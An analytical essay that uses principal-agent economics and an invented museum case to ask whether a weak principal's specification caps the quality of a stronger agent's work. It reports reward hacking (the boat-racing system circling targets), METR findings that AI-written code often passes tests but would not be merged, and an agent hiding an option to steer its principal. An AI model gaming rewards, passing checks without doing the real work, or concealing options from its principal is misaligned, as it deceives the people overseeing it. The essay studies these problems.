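# How far a weaker principal's specification limits the quality of a stronger agent's work

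## What is claimed about weak principals and strong agents

A client who hires an expert sets the task, even though she knows less about the work than the expert does. She has to say in advance what she wants, and she may be unable to judge the result. Suppose the owner of a small museum hires an engineer to build a climate system for the room where she stores paintings. She can specify a temperature, a budget and a place for the machinery, and she can read a thermometer once the system is running. But she cannot follow the engineer's calculations, and the damage from a poor design may take years to appear in the paint.

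Does a principal's lack of knowledge limit the quality of the work she gets, and if so, how? Economists have studied related problems for decades in principal-agent theory. The question now arises for AI too, because people give AI systems work they could not do themselves and disagree about what limits the results. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, for instance, disputes the view that AI capability is the main limit on automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend.

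### Principals, agents and specifications

The principal is the person, firm, government or AI model that sets the task. The agent is the person, firm or AI system that does the work for the principal, and here it is always the more capable of the two. In weak-to-strong generalization, for example, the principal is a weaker model that provides the labels for training a stronger model, and the stronger model comes to outperform it.

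Economists apply the terms "principal" and "agent" widely. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), lists shareholders and top executives, an insurance company and car owners, and a public authority and its suppliers. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, trace the difficulty in all such relationships to the agent having both different objectives from the principal and information that she lacks. If their objectives were the same, the two would only have to coordinate. If the agent had no private information, the principal could write a contract that made it do exactly what she would do in its place.

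The private information takes two forms. In hidden action, also called moral hazard, the agent does something the principal cannot observe, such as skipping a tedious check. In hidden knowledge, or adverse selection, the agent knows something about its costs or preferences that the principal does not. Laffont and Martimort add a separate problem, nonverifiability, in which both parties know afterwards what happened but no court can establish it. They also quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed in 1968 that the principal picks the agent for its specialised knowledge and so "can never hope to completely check the agent's performance".

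In the usual models the principal knows what a given result is worth to her, but the museum owner may not. Her position is closer to that of a customer buying what Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, call credence goods: goods and services where the expert knows better than the customer what quality the customer needs. A mechanic who has diagnosed a fault can supply the right repair at a fair price, or can use the customer's ignorance to cheat him. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that even after the customer has paid, he may not know whether he needed the repair or whether the mechanic carried it out.

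The specification is what the principal states in advance about the work. It may consist of goals, requirements, a design, a set of tests or, for an AI system, a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a score to each action in each situation. Work conforms if it meets the specification as written, whether or not it is what the principal had in mind. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race, so its play conformed to the reward but not to what the designers wanted.

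Economists would say that the designers had written an incomplete contract, an agreement that does not say what should happen in every case that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a complete contingent contract as an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the principal's objective, but people can almost never write one. They cannot foresee every case, working out and drafting terms for the cases they do foresee costs money, and some terms depend on facts that no court could verify. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has gaps, since the parties presumably do not intend delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point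 to present-day language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to attach the right reward to each.

A contract can assign the right to decide matters it cannot specify. *Popular information* (Ellingsen, Persson and Persson, 2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' plain account of the theory, presents this as the main idea of Oliver Hart's work on incomplete contracts. The museum owner's contract could leave every unlisted matter to the engineer, or require him to ask her. The choice matters a good deal when one person has the right to decide and the other has the knowledge.

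The last term is the acceptance test, which is whatever the principal uses to decide whether to accept finished work. It may be a thermometer reading, an inspection by a second expert or a general impression. Software teams often write these tests as programs. According to O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development*, a guide to working with AI coding agents, these programs are valuable because they turn part of a human judgement into a check that anyone can repeat.

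Specifying work and accepting it call for different abilities. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the operator of a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer" for any work it buys in. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the capability to understand where and when the site needs work, specify it, set standards, supervise it, and then review and accept the result. The guide also quotes a narrower definition from the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which the customer specifies the product and then assesses whether it meets the specification. A customer who checks only against her own specification will miss whatever she forgot to put in it, but she might notice the gap if she understands why the site needs the work.

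### Three claims that are easily confused

People who say that a weak principal limits a strong agent may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the specification caps quality, so that no agent, however capable, can deliver better work than the principal can specify. Writers on AI-assisted software development make similar claims. Levin, in *The Real Bottleneck in AI Development Isn't the Model, It's the Spec*, argues that coding agents build exactly what the user specifies and fill the gaps with assumptions, often producing code that is plausible but wrong. *Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation* estimates that a model ten times smarter, given the same limited context, would make only a slightly better slide deck for a board meeting. Both are newsletter essays, so they are evidence that people hold the claim, but not that it is true. They also support something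 weaker than a cap. Levin writes that vague requirements widen the range of possible outcomes, and a wider range can include better work as well as worse. In the slide-deck example, the missing context is in documents, inboxes and people's heads, and an agent with access to those could pick up much of it without the principal specifying anything more.

The obvious reply is that people have always done good work from poor specifications. Brooker (2025) argues that most programs start from fuzzy, incomplete and ambiguous requirements, which developers fill in from context, common sense and their experience of similar projects. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point about contracts in general, where law and shared culture supply unwritten terms. The reply holds only to the extent that the agent understands those terms and is willing to honour them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat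 building AI systems that can fill gaps in this way as a research problem, not as an ability designers may assume.

The limit may instead lie in the principal's ability to judge. On this view, she need not describe good work in advance, but she must recognise it when she sees it, because otherwise she cannot reject bad work or pay more for good work. This is a different claim, since many people can recognise what they could not have described. Someone who could never draw up plans for a comfortable chair can still tell whether a chair is comfortable by sitting in it. Conversely, the museum owner could copy a correct humidity requirement from a handbook but be unable to check whether the finished system met it.

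The most modest claim is that ignorant principals get worse work on average, or get bad work more often, but that their ignorance doesn't cap the quality of the work, and some of them do very well. johnswentworth (2023) takes roughly this position in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, expecting problems by default, but not in every case, when clients hand over thinking they could not do themselves.

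A single piece of work better than anything the principal could have specified would refute the claim that the specification caps quality. It would not refute the more modest claim that a principal's ignorance usually makes the work worse. Testing that claim requires comparing well-informed principals with badly informed ones. Even if the comparison showed that ignorance lowers quality, it would not show that the specification caps quality.

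### Four designs for one storeroom

Suppose that in the invented museum case only four climate systems are possible, and all of them keep the temperature steady. The owner specifies a steady temperature and machinery inside the storeroom, where she thinks her staff will find it easiest to maintain. She does not mention humidity, because she does not know that swings in humidity crack paint.

| Machinery | Humidity | Other features | Worth to the owner | Conforms? |
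|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corridor | Steady all year | No water near the paintings | 10 | No |
| In the storeroom | Steady all year | A water pipe runs near the paintings | 9 | Yes |
| In the storeroom | Drifts every summer | A water pipe runs near the paintings | 6 | Yes |
| In the storeroom | Uncontrolled | None | 2 | Yes |

Her specification has two kinds of fault. Humidity is an omitted requirement, meaning something she cares about (or would, if she knew about it) that the specification does not mention. The demand for machinery inside the storeroom is a design flaw, meaning something the specification requires that does not serve her purpose.

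Two numbers describe what the specification does for her. Guaranteed quality is the value to the principal of the worst conforming work, and best permitted quality is the value of the best. If *C* is the set of conforming designs and *v*(*d*) is what design *d* is worth to her, then

guaranteed quality = min *v*(*d*) over all *d* in *C* = 2

best permitted quality = max *v*(*d*) over all *d* in *C* = 9

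Adding a requirement can only remove designs from *C*, so as long as at least one design remains, guaranteed quality cannot fall and best permitted quality cannot rise. Omissions lower guaranteed quality. If the owner added a demand for steady humidity all year, the designs worth 2 and 6 would drop out and guaranteed quality would rise to 9. Design flaws lower best permitted quality, which would rise to 10 if she removed the demand about the machinery, while guaranteed quality would stay at 2. A specification consisting only of "keep my paintings safe", read literally, would have a best permitted quality of 10 even if its author knew nothing about climate control. A principal's lack of knowledge lowers best permitted quality only when she writes down a wrong belief as a requirement.

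The design she receives depends on the engineer. Assume that designs worth less to her also cost less to build. An engineer who minimises his costs delivers the design worth 2, which still meets the contract. One who cares about her purpose but treats her instructions as fixed delivers the design worth 9. If he is also allowed to propose changes, he can tell her that the machinery should go in the corridor, and if she agrees, she gets the design worth 10.

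That last outcome is awkward for the claim that the specification caps quality. A defender could answer that the work still does not exceed the specification because the owner has revised it, but the revision came from the engineer. If the specification can include whatever the agent teaches the principal, the claim means little more than that conforming work conforms. The claim has content only if it is about what the owner could have specified alone and in advance, and the example contradicts that version.

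The claim about judging is more defensible, but it has limits. If the owner's only acceptance test is a thermometer, the three conforming designs look the same to her and she cannot pay more for the best one, so a cost-minimising engineer has no reason to deliver anything worth more than 2. Suppose a visiting conservator advises her to hang a humidity gauge in the room for a week in spring, and the engineer expects this. The design worth 2 would now fail, but the design worth 6 would pass because its humidity drifts only in summer, so the engineer would build that one. Her check raises the result from 2 to 6, which is still not good. An engineer who cares about the paintings delivers 9 whether or not she owns a gauge, so her ability to judge limits only what she can secure from an agent with other aims.

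To guarantee quality, someone must also enforce the specification. If the owner wrote humidity into the contract but kept checking only with a thermometer, the cost-minimiser could breach the contract by delivering the design worth 2, and the owner would not find out until the paint cracked.

As for the modest claim, suppose half of all engineers minimise cost, half care about the client's purpose, and neither kind proposes changes. An owner who cannot tell them apart and has only her thermometer can expect (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5. A better-informed owner, who would have asked for the corridor design and known how to check it, gets 10, so ignorance lowers the first owner's expected result by 4.5. But if a few engineers do propose changes, an ignorant owner who happens to hire one of them can still get the best system of the four.

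The agent's aims are not always fixed in advance, either. Hart and Moore (2008) argue in *Contracts as Reference Points* that each party judges its treatment against the outcomes the contract permits, and that a party who feels shortchanged "shades", or holds back on performance. An engineer who at first cared about the paintings might settle for the design worth 6 after a quarrel over his fee.

A specification sets only a range for the quality of the work. The agent's aims, its discretion to interpret or depart from its instructions, and the checks the principal can make determine where in that range the work falls, or whether it rises above the top. These factors have to be examined one at a time, along with the omissions and design flaws that set the two ends of the range, but their effects depend on one another. Permission to propose changes brought the owner from 9 to 10 because the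 engineer wanted the paintings to last and because she believed him. An engineer with other aims could use the same permission to talk her into a more expensive system she does not need, and she would have to judge that proposal with the same limited knowledge.

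## Requirements the specification leaves out

Because the museum owner forgot to include humidity in her contract, it allowed a climate system worth 2 as well as one worth 9. The omission doesn't explain why an engineer would choose to build the worse one. That choice depends on whether controlling humidity competes with the requirements she pays for, and on whether the engineer has his own reason to care about it.

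### Two attributes and one budget

Suppose the museum now has a working system and a yearly budget of 10 to run it. It spends *a* on keeping the temperature steady and *b* on humidity, so *a* + *b* cannot exceed 10. The result is worth √*a* + √*b* to the owner, so each further unit spent on either helps less than the one before. The museum currently spends 3 on each and leaves 4 unspent. The owner then hires a manager whose pay depends only on *a*.

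| Stage | *a* | *b* | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the manager arrives | 3 | 3 | 3.46 |
| He has used the unspent money | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| He has also used the humidity money | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The incomplete reward works well at first, because the manager spends the idle money on temperature control and the owner gains. But his pay still rises with *a*, and the only money left is in the humidity budget. When he starts to move that money, each unit adds about 0.19 to the value of the temperature control and takes about 0.29 from the value of the humidity control. He continues only because the money earns him more when it is spent on temperature, and the owner ends up worse off than before she hired him.

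Most of the damage comes late. The owner is better off than at the start until the humidity budget falls to about 0.10, so even a crude rule would protect her. If the contract required at least 1 for humidity, the manager would stop at (9, 1), which is worth 4.00, compared with 4.47 for the best division, (5, 5).

### Why weak incentives can be better

The same problem arises when schools pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Critics would rather pay a fixed wage because they expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills in the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show that the critics can be right, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

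In their model an agent divides effort among several tasks, and the principal pays a fixed sum plus a rate for whatever she can measure. Suppose she can measure task 1, with some error, but cannot measure task 2 at all. If she wants some effort on both, the best rate for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the agent's cost of extra effort on each task rises as he does more of that task, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task raises his cost of extra effort on the other. r measures the agent's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the error in measuring task 1.

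The denominator reflects the older explanation for weak incentives, that measurement error makes pay partly a matter of luck and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for that. The numerator adds a second reason, which is the effect of one task on the other. If the tasks compete for the agent's time, C₁₂ is positive, and the principal should pay less for task 1, the measured task, because more of it means less of task 2. If task 2 matters enough to her, the best rate for task 1 can be zero or negative. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and she should pay more for task 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom's central result is that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any task that competes with it.

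Suppose the museum manager also takes some pride in the humidity control and values it at 2√*b*. He earns *p* for each unit of *a* and can divide the budget of 10 as he likes. He moves money to temperature until the pay for one more unit equals the satisfaction he would lose, which leaves *b* = 1/*p*², as long as that is no more than 10.

| Pay per unit of *a* | *a* | *b* | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
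| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 9.75 | 0.25 | 3.62 |
| 4 | 9.94 | 0.06 | 3.40 |

Higher pay gets the owner more of what she measures but leaves her worse off. With no pay, though, this manager would spend everything on humidity, so the best rate in the example is low but above zero.

In some cases the best rate is zero. Contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can badly disrupt the household. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because the client cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that a job with none of these is worth nothing to her, and that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides it. If she pays a fixed price, she can ask for a sensible division and get it, but any bonus for speed would move all his attention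 to speed. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily, and their contracts often do reward timely completion. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that bonuses may be rare because homeowners often change the design during the work, which would nullify a deadline clause.

The case for paying experts a fixed fee relies on their willingness to do some of the unmeasured work. Where that is doubtful, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest changing the job. For example, one teacher could teach basic skills, with strong incentives, and another could teach higher-order thinking for a fixed wage, so that neither could neglect one task to be paid for the other. An employer can also forbid outside activities that compete for the agent's time, which makes sense mainly when the work is hard to measure and reward.

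### Savings that the contract allows

Even without a bonus, a contractor paid a fixed price has a reason to neglect what the contract leaves out, because it keeps whatever it saves. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) use this incentive to analyze when a government should hire a private firm rather than provide a service itself.

In their model, the provider can put effort into finding two kinds of change, and the contract is too vague to forbid either. One kind cuts costs but lowers quality. If effort *e* saves *c*(*e*) and reduces quality by *q*(*e*), the socially optimal effort satisfies *c*′(*e*) − *q*′(*e*) = 1, where one more unit of effort saves one unit net of lost quality. A private contractor bears none of the lost quality, so it continues until *c*′(*e*) = 1 and puts too much effort into cutting costs. The other kind of change improves quality.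 The contractor must negotiate a price for it with the government and gets half the gain, so it puts too little effort into improvements. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change. He takes lost quality into account when he looks for savings, but he puts too little effort into both kinds because he receives at most half the net benefit of any change, and less if the government could replace him and keep his ideas.

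In the model, private provision therefore always costs less, but its quality may be lower or higher. Quality can be higher because the contractor thinks of improvements the government never specified and sells them to a buyer who can recognise their value. This is a problem for the claim that the specification caps quality.

Hart and colleagues' main application is to prisons. They estimate that private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10 percent cheaper per prisoner than public ones, mostly because of lower labour costs. Contracts covered a great deal. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards for adult institutions, and its food rules covered the number of meals, their calories and the time between them. Its standard on the use of force, however, did little more than restrict force to "justifiable" self-defence, protecting people or property,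 and preventing escapes, and only as a last resort. A contract in Tennessee required only a quarter of the security staff to have a year's experience when the prison opened and during its first year.

These are the areas where a contractor could save money by hiring cheaper guards, and there is some evidence of harm. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff and 30 uses of force. Two public prisons reported 21 and 51 injuries, and 4 and 6 uses of force. The state's report rated all three prisons very highly and gave these figures little weight because the prisons may have recorded incidents differently. In New Jersey, ESMOR ran a detention centre for immigrants where a riot broke out in 1995. Its contract specified the types of workers it should hire, but allowed it to employ people who had guarded goods in warehouses. ESMOR also gave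 its guards less training than the contract required, but this was a breach of the contract rather than an omission from it.

Hart and colleagues say that no systematic evidence on quality existed, and they cite a survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico that favoured the private one. The prison cases show that contractors could save money at the expense of quality, but not how often they did. The model predicts that the same incentives cause little trouble elsewhere. A rubbish collector who hires cheaper workers does little damage to the service. A weapons maker could do a lot of damage, but the government can write performance requirements into the contract, and it gains from the private firm's stronger incentive to improve the design.

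### When an incomplete reward can do unlimited damage

In the museum example, the manager could do only limited harm because the humidity budget could not fall below zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an AI system optimises an incomplete reward and the omitted attributes can fall much further.

In their model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, each with a lowest possible level. Her utility *U* rises with every attribute. A constraint function *C* limits which combinations are possible, and it also rises with every attribute because they all use some of the same limited resources. Both functions are continuous. She gives the AI system a proxy, a reward that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The system then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as possible.

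Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, which would increase its score. The result may still be acceptable to the person. In the museum example with a minimum of 1 for humidity, the manager drove the omitted attribute as low as the contract allowed, and the owner was still better off than at the start.

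The second theorem gives a condition under which the result must be bad. It concerns the set of possible states worth at least *u*, where *u* is any level of utility, however low. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every *u*, then every incomplete proxy is dangerous in the following sense. For each *u* and each omitted attribute there is a threshold, and if the attribute's lowest possible level is below it, fully optimising the proxy leads to utility of *u* or less. If the set is not compact for some *u*, not every incomplete proxy is dangerous in this way.

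The proof uses the same exchange as before. Among the states worth at least *u*, one has the highest proxy score, because a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. If an omitted attribute can still fall in that state, the system can lower it slightly and raise a named one. The new state has a higher proxy score, so it must be worth less than *u*. The highest possible proxy score therefore lies outside the set of states worth at least *u*, and a system that keeps raising the proxy must leave that set.

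Compactness roughly means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or unacceptable to the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give sufficient conditions for it. *U* and *C* must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and each unit of an attribute must use at least some minimum amount of resources. The gain in utility per unit of resources, which they call an attribute's sensitivity, must never rise as the attribute increases and must approach zero.

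The condition would fail if the museum owner valued the sum *a* + *b* instead of the sum of the square roots. She would then lose nothing when the manager moved money from humidity to temperature, because a gain in one attribute would fully make up for a loss in the other. Her specification would be just as incomplete, but (10, 0) would be as good as (5, 5).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers reward. The example uses invented functions, not measurements from a real recommender system.

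The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the damage starts. It describes a system that pursues a fixed proxy to the limit, and a real agent might stop long before that. It doesn't establish whether more capable agents go further, either.

### Omissions that do no harm

An omission does no harm if the agent can't use the forgotten attribute's resources elsewhere. If the museum had separate budgets, with 7 available only for temperature and 3 only for humidity, the manager would raise *a* to 7 and leave *b* alone, since cutting it would gain him nothing. The owner would get 4.38.

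The omission may also be harmless if the agent values what the principal left out, as the manager with some pride in his humidity control did at low rates of pay. But in the last table he let humidity fall almost to nothing when the pay for temperature was high enough, so his concern for the paintings was enough only when it was strong relative to the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to acquire a similar concern. They see misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem and not merely the result of poor engineering, and they argue that AI systems must learn to see a reason against any action that human communities consider wrongful, as people do without being told.

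Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies that don't rely on the agent's concern. One is to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. In the museum, this would stop the manager at (7, 3). Any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain, but the system would have to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody had listed for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to do reliably.

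Another remedy is to let the person change the proxy at regular intervals or switch the system off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the system could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before she could react. The analysis therefore assumes an "efficient" system, which reduces an omitted attribute only when it needs the resources for a named one. If she always rewards the most sensitive attributes and can intervene often relative to the system's speed, her utility rises until too many attributes are equally sensitive for her to choose among them. The museum owner could reward temperature until the manager reached (7, 3), then reward humidity until he reached (5, 5). She would get the best possible result, 4.47, even though neither instruction mentioned both attributes.

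With more attributes, this second method is not guaranteed to reach the best result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two methods does reach it if *U* is concave and *C* is convex. At each step, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system trades one for the other while holding the rest fixed.

These remedies suit a principal who knows what she values but can't put all of it into one reward. The museum owner has a different problem, unawareness, which means not having thought of a possibility. She would never switch the reward to humidity, because she doesn't know it matters. Someone would have to tell her, or she would have to notice the damage while she could still stop it.

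### Code that passes the tests

The work of AI coding agents can show how much an incomplete acceptance test misses. Software projects often check a proposed change, called a pull request, by running automated tests. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge it into the main code, and they look for things the tests don't cover. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with maintainers' judgements.

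In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. Maintainers had averaged 1.3 hours per task. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

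| Problem found by the reviewers | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The reviewers estimated that the passing attempts would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original tasks took.

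The larger comparison is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which an AI system succeeds if its code passes automated tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues. The code came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The number of changes that passed the tests ranged from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

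The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which these were, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with a merge rate of 34 percent would score 50. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. About half the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. The adjusted gap varied from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

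Some of the rejected code was merely verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. Other code broke something elsewhere in the project or failed to solve the original problem. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. METR had asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the comparison easier for the AI systems. Tests can also reject good work, but in a small check METR found this for only 1 of 27 issues.

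Both studies show that passing the tests is a poor guide to whether code is ready to use. They are weaker evidence that agents neglect quality in order to pass. In the 2025 study, the agent never saw the tests, and its instructions told it to run any formatting checks the project had, so some of the faults were failures to follow instructions. Problems outside the main function were about as common in attempts that failed the tests as in those that passed, but only four attempts passed, which is too few to settle the matter. The neglect could have begun in training. METR suggests that rewarding models with automatic scores may improve them more at work those scores can measure than at other work, but neither study tested this.

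The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults and doesn't claim that the models can't write code that maintainers would accept. It says models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might do better. A maintainer who points out missing documentation does much the same as the museum owner who switches the reward to humidity, and she can do it because she knows what the project needs. A client who could only run the tests would have accepted every change that passed.

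## Whether the loss grows as the agent becomes more capable

In the budget example, a less able museum manager might have spent the idle money without noticing that he could also move the humidity money. The owner would then have had a result worth 4.38 instead of 3.16. But the manager might also have wasted the idle money, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't show which is more likely. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether a principal with a faulty specification should want a more capable agent.

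### Hanson's challenge

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a future in which AI systems get better and better at pursuing easily measured goals, such as company profits or a low number of complaints to the police, until these no longer track what people want. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) replies by treating this as a claim about principals and agents. An agent can earn "agency rents", or pay beyond what it would take to hire him, because the principal can't see everything he knows and does. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. A principal who gets twice as much done would then lose about twice as much but still be better off. Hanson read Christiano as expecting losses to grow so much faster than gains that people would end up worse off.

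Hanson knows of nothing in the economic literature showing that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things equal. Economists have found that agency problems get harder when more of the agent's actions are hidden, when results are noisier, when the parties are impatient or averse to risk, and when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and the rents in those models are usually modest. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and he suspects that the child would do better with more capable ones. He argues that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has the burden of showing it.

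Armstrong (2019) responded with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya deposed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents under institutions strong enough to punish gross abuse, and that powerful AI systems might escape such punishment. But his examples are weak evidence about the effect of ability because, as one commenter pointed out, they don't show whether ministers depose child monarchs more often than adult ones, who are presumably harder to outwit.

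Another comment on Armstrong's post contains a stronger objection to Hanson's case. If every agent in a model is perfectly rational, intelligence never varies, so the model can't show the effect of increasing it.

### What the usual models assume

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) looked for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They say they searched extensively and spoke with several contract theorists, and they found two. One theorist, Takuro Yamashita, told them that economists could easily write such models but that their questions rarely call for one. Studies of exploitative contracts, for example, usually model a sophisticated firm and a naive individual who signs its contract. Much of Carlier and Davidson's argument rests on what they failed to find, but they did not explain how they searched.

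They also object that in nearly all the models, the principal knows every action the agent can take. The economist Daniel Garrett illustrated the problem for them with an AI system rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide. A principal who thinks the only method is to capture and store the gas might unknowingly reward a chemical reaction that kills everyone. Garrett suggested that economists pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so immediate. He warned against reading economists' work as showing that such cases can't happen.

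Carlier and Davidson's third objection is that the best contract depends heavily on details such as how effort turns into output, so a finding about one kind of job may not carry over to another.

None of this shows that more capable agents do more harm, and Carlier and Davidson don't claim it does. They expect rents to rise if AI systems take on work that is harder to monitor, and to fall if many copies of a system compete for the same job. When they asked Christiano what he had meant, he said he did not expect unusually high rents. He was worried that AI systems would gradually grow rich on ordinary rents and come to rival humanity for influence, which is a different problem from the quality of their work.

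Hanson replied in the comments that he had only assigned the burden of proof, and had not called the literature strong evidence against Christiano. He argued that critics can complain about the assumptions of any theory, and that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. If models without unawareness failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had strong reason to add it. He concluded that critics must either say that unawareness of AI actions differs in kind or scale from ordinary unawareness, or build the missing models themselves.

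Carlier and Davidson answered that the economists they had consulted thought such models taught little, because the conclusions followed so directly from the assumptions. Hanson pointed out that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful. Carlier and Davidson then granted that the more extreme AI scenarios need unawareness on a far larger scale than people have seen before, and that this counts against those scenarios. But they thought a sudden and very large gap in intelligence would fairly naturally lead to unawareness on that scale.

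Hanson is right that nobody in this exchange showed that losses grow with ability. But if Carlier and Davidson describe the models correctly, economists had hardly studied the disputed case, so their failure to find a problem is weak evidence that none exists.

### Contracts between people who know of different options

A small group of economists studies unawareness in contracts, though usually the agent is the unaware party, not the principal. In *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012), the worker has never thought about how hard to work and follows habit. The employer can offer a vague contract and leave him to his habits, or spell out the choice and then pay him to choose well. The vague contract is better for her if his habits are already close to what she wants. Unawareness persists when most workers are unaware, because contracts stay vague and nobody learns of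 the choice. When few workers are unaware, contracts become explicit and the rest find out.

In *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*, Auster (2012) describes a manager who has never considered that his firm might have to recall a product. If the owner doesn't mention the possibility, she can hire him for less, because the contract can pay him the minimum after a recall and he won't ask to be compensated for that risk. If she does mention it, she can use a recall as evidence that he was careless, which makes it cheaper to motivate him. She therefore does best to mention events that are unlikely but would reveal a lot about his effort.

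The museum owner's case requires a model in which the principal is the unaware party. Zhao's *Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (2008) allows for this, since either side may be surprised by what the other does after signing. Carlier and Davidson describe a model in which a worker can raise his short-run performance in a way that reduces the employer's future benefit, and the employer doesn't know that he can. As expected, he does so and she loses.

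The complaint about obvious conclusions is less fair to *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2021). In its model, the principal lists the actions her agent may take, choosing from those she knows about. The agent can tell her about others before she decides. Suppose the museum owner lets an engineer choose the size of a cooling unit after he has surveyed the building, which is equally likely to need a little cooling or a lot. He tends to prefer larger units than she does.

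| Unit | Worth to owner, little cooling needed | Worth to owner, a lot needed | Worth to engineer, little needed | Worth to engineer, a lot needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Medium | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Large | 3 | 6 | 4 | 9 |

If she knows about all three, she permits only the small and medium units. He always installs the medium one, which is worth 8 to her and on average 6 to him. Now suppose she has never heard of the medium unit and he doesn't mention it. Permitting only the small unit or only the large one would give her an average of 4.5. If she permits both, he installs the small unit when the building needs little cooling and the large one when it needs a lot. She then gets an average of 7.5 and he gets 7. By hiding the medium unit, he gets her to permit the large one, which she would otherwise have forbidden.

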